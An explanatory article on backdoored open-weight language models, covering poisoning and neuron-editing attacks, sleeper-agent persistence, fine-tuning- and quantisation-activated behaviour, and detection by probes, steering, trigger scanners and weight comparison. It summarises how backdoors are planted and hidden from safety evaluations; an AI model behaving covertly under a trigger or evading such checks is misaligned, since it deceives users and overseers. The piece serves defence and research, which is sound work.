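*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a language model whose hidden behaviour is triggered by the software tools around it rather than by a phrase, so someone who only chats with the model would never see it. Rare trigger phrases are almost as hard to find, since 200 test prompts had about a one in a million chance of containing a trigger made of two random tokens.

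### How little an attacker needs

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she first found that fine-tuning could make the model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to, so she then built a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

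Others have had similar results. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained a LoRA for each of five open-weight models with different architectures. When the models worked on one software project, they added a potentially malicious change to all their output, but they behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an earlier demonstration that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card. Anyone equipped to fine-tune a model as a hobby could therefore plant a backdoor in one.

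Attackers can sometimes plant a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described a technique called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the edited models passed standard safety evaluations, then issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can run programs and open files.

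A backdoor may also come from the fine-tuner's own training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a clean base model on a stranger's dataset could create the backdoor without knowing it.

Poisoning can also happen during pre-training, before a company releases the model. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents could create a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a much smaller share of its data.

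According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the researchers tested the models on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce nonsense, so the researchers measured how unpredictable the output became. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or for aims more complex than producing nonsense, such as getting round refusals. Still, a large training set evidently dilutes poisoned data less than people had assumed, so a company could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

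### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning may not erase behaviour that someone previously planted in a model. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models to misbehave under a chosen condition and then applied the usual safety training. According to the summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the behaviour survived training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them.

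*Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions a more encouraging finding, that fine-tuning can weaken backdoors. In the 2025 poisoning study, 50 to 100 good examples made the backdoor much weaker and 2,000 almost removed it, according to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*. But those examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, so whoever wrote them had to know what it was. A hobbyist's collection of recipes or dialogue contains no such examples.

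The neuron equation helps explain why ordinary data may do so little. Training changes v in proportion to the gradient of the error, L:

∂L/∂v = a(x) × ∂L/∂h′

If a(x) is zero on all the fine-tuner's examples, the gradient for v is also zero, so training does not change v. In practice, backdoors often share neurons with ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning can disturb them by accident, which may be why the results vary. A LoRA can interfere with the backdoor only through the correction it adds.

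Some attackers design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether they do by training backdoored models on clean data in two rounds, the second using programming and mathematics tasks that the attacker can't predict. Merging doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research in which malicious LoRAs kept their backdoors after people merged them with harmless ones.

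Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even while its internal numbers are disturbed. This made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, at least in the models tested. A fine-tuner who uses it still has no simple way to confirm that the backdoor is gone, because testing for it requires the trigger.

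### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

A base model can also behave well until somebody fine-tunes it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, altered several small language models so that fine-tuning by a user would bring out a planted behaviour. The attacker didn't need to know the user's dataset or do anything after publishing the model. The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on four popular, harmless datasets, for 2,000 steps with 32 examples per step.

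In one experiment, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. The table shows what percentage of these requests the altered models and Meta's originals complied with.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, altered | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
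| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, altered | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the altered 3B model looked slightly safer than Meta's. A hobbyist who chose between the two by their benchmark scores could easily have picked the altered one.

In another experiment, the planted behaviour was advertising. An altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, included the attacker's phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. This rose to 65.3% after training on mathematics and 47.2% after training on programming, but only 0.6% after training on general instructions, so the attack's success depends on the user's data. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the planted behaviour appears if it doesn't conflict with what the user is teaching the model. General instruction data may well conflict with advertising because it contains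 thousands of ordinary answers without advertisements.

The altered advertising models also lost some ability. The altered Phi-2 scored 66.5% on ARC, the set of school science questions, compared with 76.3% for a normally trained version. A fine-tuner who has both models could take the drop as a warning, but plenty of hobbyist models with no hidden behaviour have lost as much.

Fine-tuning may even activate an attack that someone designed for another purpose. *All-in-One* (2026) tested a compromised Llama 3.1 8B whose backdoor was not designed to respond to fine-tuning. Training on programming examples set off the backdoor in at most 14% of tests, and this fell to zero by 400 steps. Training on Wikipedia text set it off in 93% of tests within 100 steps, and the rate was still high after 1,500 steps. The researchers couldn't predict which data would activate it.

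The nearest result for images comes from classifiers, which label pictures rather than create them. In an attack called BadBone, the backdoor works only after the user has adapted the model to a new task, and only on pictures that contain the trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded on the adapted models about 99% of the time on standard tests. Without the adaptation, it succeeded 0.10% of the time on one test, the same as for a clean model. Two of the six published defences tested, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six poisoned models as clean. Nobody appears to have shown the same effect in the Stable Diffusion derivatives that Kang and colleagues' interviewees used.

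A model can also have hidden abilities that no attacker put there. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed only to hide that knowledge. A fine-tuner who relies on such a method should test for the knowledge again after training.

Testing the finished model can reveal a hidden behaviour that fine-tuning has activated, but the fine-tuner may blame their own data, especially because harmless training also weakens refusals in clean models. If the base model is a derivative, they can train the original release on the same data with the same settings and compare the results. A much larger change in the derivative would point to something its publisher did, though this may have been careless rather than malicious.

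### Base models that leak the fine-tuner's data

Some hobbyists train on private material, such as chat logs, diaries or a client's documents. A model normally memorises a little of its training data, and the publisher of a base model can make this worse. Zhang and co-authors showed in 2025 that an attacker can prepare a base model so that a user's training data can be recovered by the attacker, given access to the fine-tuned version. Gloaguen and colleagues treat this as different from the threat they study, because the attacker has to query the model after the user has fine-tuned it.

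*Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reviews related attacks. In one, PreCurious, the attacker adjusts the base model so it memorises private examples more strongly during fine-tuning. The survey also cites evidence that a backdoored base model increases the privacy risk to fine-tuning data in general.

An attacker can't query a model that stays on its owner's computer, so the risk begins when the fine-tuner publishes the weights or offers the model through a public chat page, which most of the image-model makers Kang and colleagues interviewed would want to do. Removing names, addresses and passwords from the examples before training is the safest precaution because it also protects against ordinary memorisation.

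A fine-tuner can also add a few invented sentences to the training data and later check whether the model completes them. If it does, it will probably reveal real training examples too. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker may be able to bring out the data with a prompt the fine-tuner doesn't know.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Many slightly different sets of weights therefore produce the same rounded copy, and a model that behaves well before rounding may behave badly afterwards. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 and 2025 that an attacker can exploit this by publishing a full-precision model that seems harmless until a user quantises it. Gloaguen and colleagues cite these attacks as the basis for their own, since in both cases the user triggers the bad behaviour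 by doing something routine.

Hobbyists are especially exposed because they quantise so many models. QLoRA, a common method, trains a LoRA on top of a quantised copy of the base model, so the planted behaviour could be active throughout training. Anyone who uses QLoRA should test the base model at that lower precision too.

### What a probe measures

Since ordinary prompts may never reveal a backdoor, some researchers look at a model's internal numbers instead. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell two kinds of prompt apart from the numbers they produce inside the model. The tester runs labelled examples of both kinds, saves the list h from one layer for each prompt, and uses logistic regression to find the weights, w, and a constant, b, that separate the two groups best. The probe then gives any new prompt a score between 0 and 1:

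s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state in the triggered examples. Fitting the probe takes little computation, but the tester has to read the model's internal state as it runs, which a web demo or ordinary API doesn't allow.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which probes predicted when models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes used only general contrasting questions, so their makers didn't need to know the trigger. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a backdoor trained to evade the probe might escape detection.

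For the Lazarus backdoors, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that probes separated triggered from untriggered text with over 96% accuracy in three models. The researchers trained the probes on known triggers, which a fine-tuner wouldn't have. In one comparison, the researchers could predict better than chance which texts would contain the trigger before it appeared, so some of the accuracy may come from other differences between the two sets of texts.

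A probe with 96% accuracy will raise about 40 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary prompts if its false-alarm and miss rates are equal. A more basic problem for someone choosing a base model is that a probe scores one prompt at a time, so it can correctly raise the alarm only if the prompt contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model already in use than to inspecting one before fine-tuning.

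### Detecting a trigger without stopping the behaviour

Finding the internal signs of a trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to switch off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that changed language when given a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal numbers into simpler patterns called features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the language change. Features in the main stream of numbers that runs through all the layers gave more control.

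Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, a blog post from 24 November 2026, tried to disable the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction, d, to the model's internal numbers while it runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. The researchers built one direction from six general questions that Anthropic had published for its own probes. If this direction represented bad intentions in general, pushing against it might disable a backdoor even when nobody knew the trigger.

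Steering the models along a direction built without the trigger disabled backdoors no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoors across a family of models without also breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but users wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so someone who steered a model on their own might not notice that it had got worse.

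Harabor and colleagues were thinking of people who download abliterated models. The experiment gives them reason to doubt one defence that takes few resources. Probes may still detect backdoors, since a direction can be good for detection even if it is useless for control.

### How a trigger-search scanner works

A scanner tries to find the trigger itself. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described one for open-weight language models that needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour. It works in four steps:

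1. It prompts the model with the markers that normally separate messages in a chat, and collects the output. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It picks out fragments that stand out in the collected text.
3. It puts each fragment into prompts and measures how the model responds. Triggers tend to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make the output much more predictable.
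4. It returns the most suspicious fragments in order, as candidate triggers.

The scanner measures predictability with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. A fragment that causes a drop like this in many unrelated prompts is a good candidate for a trigger.

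The scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger phrase, which makes the search easier. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

It also needs no training and only runs the model forwards, which takes much less memory than fine-tuning. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some backdoored through LoRA. At 16 bits per weight, the largest would take up about 28 gigabytes, but a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14, which fits on many hobbyists' graphics cards. *Sleeper agents*, a blog post named after Anthropic's paper, describes planting a backdoor in Mistral-7B and then detecting it without using knowledge of the trigger.

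Microsoft calls the false-positive rate low, but if backdoors are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. Only about one flagged model in 23 would have a backdoor. The scanner's candidate triggers are easy to check, though. The fine-tuner can add each one to some ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change in a harmful way, ideally with the model's tools disconnected.

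Missed backdoors are a bigger problem because a fine-tuner who gets a clean report has nothing further to test. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It is less reliable when the output varies, as with the insecure code that Paxton-Fear's model produced. It may also miss triggers that publishers add to identify their own models. Microsoft tried it only on language models, so the makers of image models have no equivalent.

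*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their poisoning data. The researchers used a backdoor that responded to a broad theme rather than a fixed phrase. They drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a topic, and only one related to the backdoor. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, so the result doesn't measure how often the scanner misses backdoors. But the scanner has little to analyse if its first step finds nothing.

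Even when Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the behaviour a trigger caused, they could work out the trigger only for simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. In Briefly's *Three clues your LLM may be poisoned*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, says his team can find the trigger if someone tells them that the model has a backdoor. Fine-tuners don't start with that knowledge.

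### Comparing the weights with the original

If a base model derives from a known release, a fine-tuner can compare the two sets of weights without searching for the trigger. For each neuron i, the relative size of the change is

rᵢ = |wᵢ′ − wᵢ| / |wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the neuron's list of weights in the original release and wᵢ′ is the same list in the derivative. According to Microsoft's advice on Lazarus, ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while a planted neuron involves a large change to a few lists. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons of the relevant type, so ten edited ones would hardly affect an average, and the fine-tuner has to look at the largest values of r instead. The calculation needs both sets of files and some disk space, but no graphics card, because it doesn't run the model.

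Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits if a user asks them to look. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, who objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this method. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't show that agents would catch edits an attacker had designed to evade them.

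Other methods examine what the changes made by fine-tuning do. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and found that the comparison helped an auditor identify hidden behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes WeightWatch, which looks for behaviour added during fine-tuning and doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

These comparisons are much less useful if the backdoor came from ordinary training. A malicious LoRA of the kind AISLE tested may change the weights in the same broad way as a benign one. The publisher can also add a backdoor during a real fine-tune, which provides a good explanation for every change. If the original release contains the backdoor, comparing a copy with it will show no difference.

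The dispute over Paxton-Fear's demonstration is partly about how useful comparison is. Semgrep argued that inspection fails because of the nature of weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replied that the real problem is integrity, and called for a verified line of descent, training that others can reproduce, and files that show when someone has altered them. These measures would help with Lazarus, where an intruder changes a clean model, but not much with a hobbyist model whose publisher planted the backdoor, unless the publisher had to release everything needed to repeat the training.

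### What mathematicians have proved about undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a tester who can only send it inputs, and has realistic computing power, won't find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. This result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from somebody who reads the weights.

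Their other main result covers testers who have both the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. In the main example, a layer of random numbers transforms the input, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker chooses those numbers dishonestly but otherwise trains the model normally. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

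If their assumptions hold, these proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model. They don't show that attackers can hide backdoors this well in the language models people download today, which have a very different structure and have all their layers trained. In practice, attackers usually fine-tune on poisoned examples, which can leave the traces that Microsoft's scanner looks for. If a particular scanner misses a backdoor, that doesn't prove the backdoor is undetectable in the mathematical sense.

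In the proof about visible weights, the attacker trained the model, so there is no clean original to compare it with. A secret edit to a published Llama model is easier to detect, because anyone can compare the edited file with Meta's.

### How many backdoored models people have found

Researchers planted the backdoors in all the experiments above. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, and Kirkwood argued that talk of "sleeper agents" went further than the evidence. There is no reliable count of base models with malicious trained behaviour in real use.

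Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. That figure covers programs hidden in files, so it doesn't show how many models have hidden behaviour trained into their weights.

The number of backdoors people find depends on how many models they examine and how good their tests are, as well as on how common backdoors are:

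expected finds = n × q × s

The expected number of finds is nqs, where n is the number of models examined, q is the share of models that have a backdoor, and s is the chance that the test catches one. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that researchers examine 1,000 random models with a test that catches half of all backdoors. The expected number of finds is then 0.05, and the chance of finding none is about 95%. Yet at that rate of backdoors, Hugging Face's 3.2 million repositories would include about 320 backdoored models.

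If the researchers find no backdoors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6% of models. That would still allow about 19,000 repositories with backdoors. The 50% catch rate is invented and may be far too high for a well-designed backdoor.

Victims may not report backdoors. Someone whose model writes insecure code will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since clean models write insecure code too. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, and that existing copies keep circulating after a publisher withdraws one. A backdoored model could therefore stay in use for a long time without anyone connecting the separate failures.

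There are also good reasons to think backdoors are rare. Attackers have easier methods, such as the password-stealing program that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 and worked as soon as someone ran it. A backdoor helps an attacker only if the right person uses the model in the right setting, and attackers have little to gain from most hobbyist projects. A model that writes horror stories can't steal a password if it has no access to files or the internet.

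The incentive is stronger for coding models and agents, which can run commands on their users' machines. Fine-tuners who build these have more reason to start from a developer's original release and to run the finished model in an isolated environment. Microsoft recommends limiting an agent's permissions and network access, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures limit the damage from a backdoor even if every test missed it.
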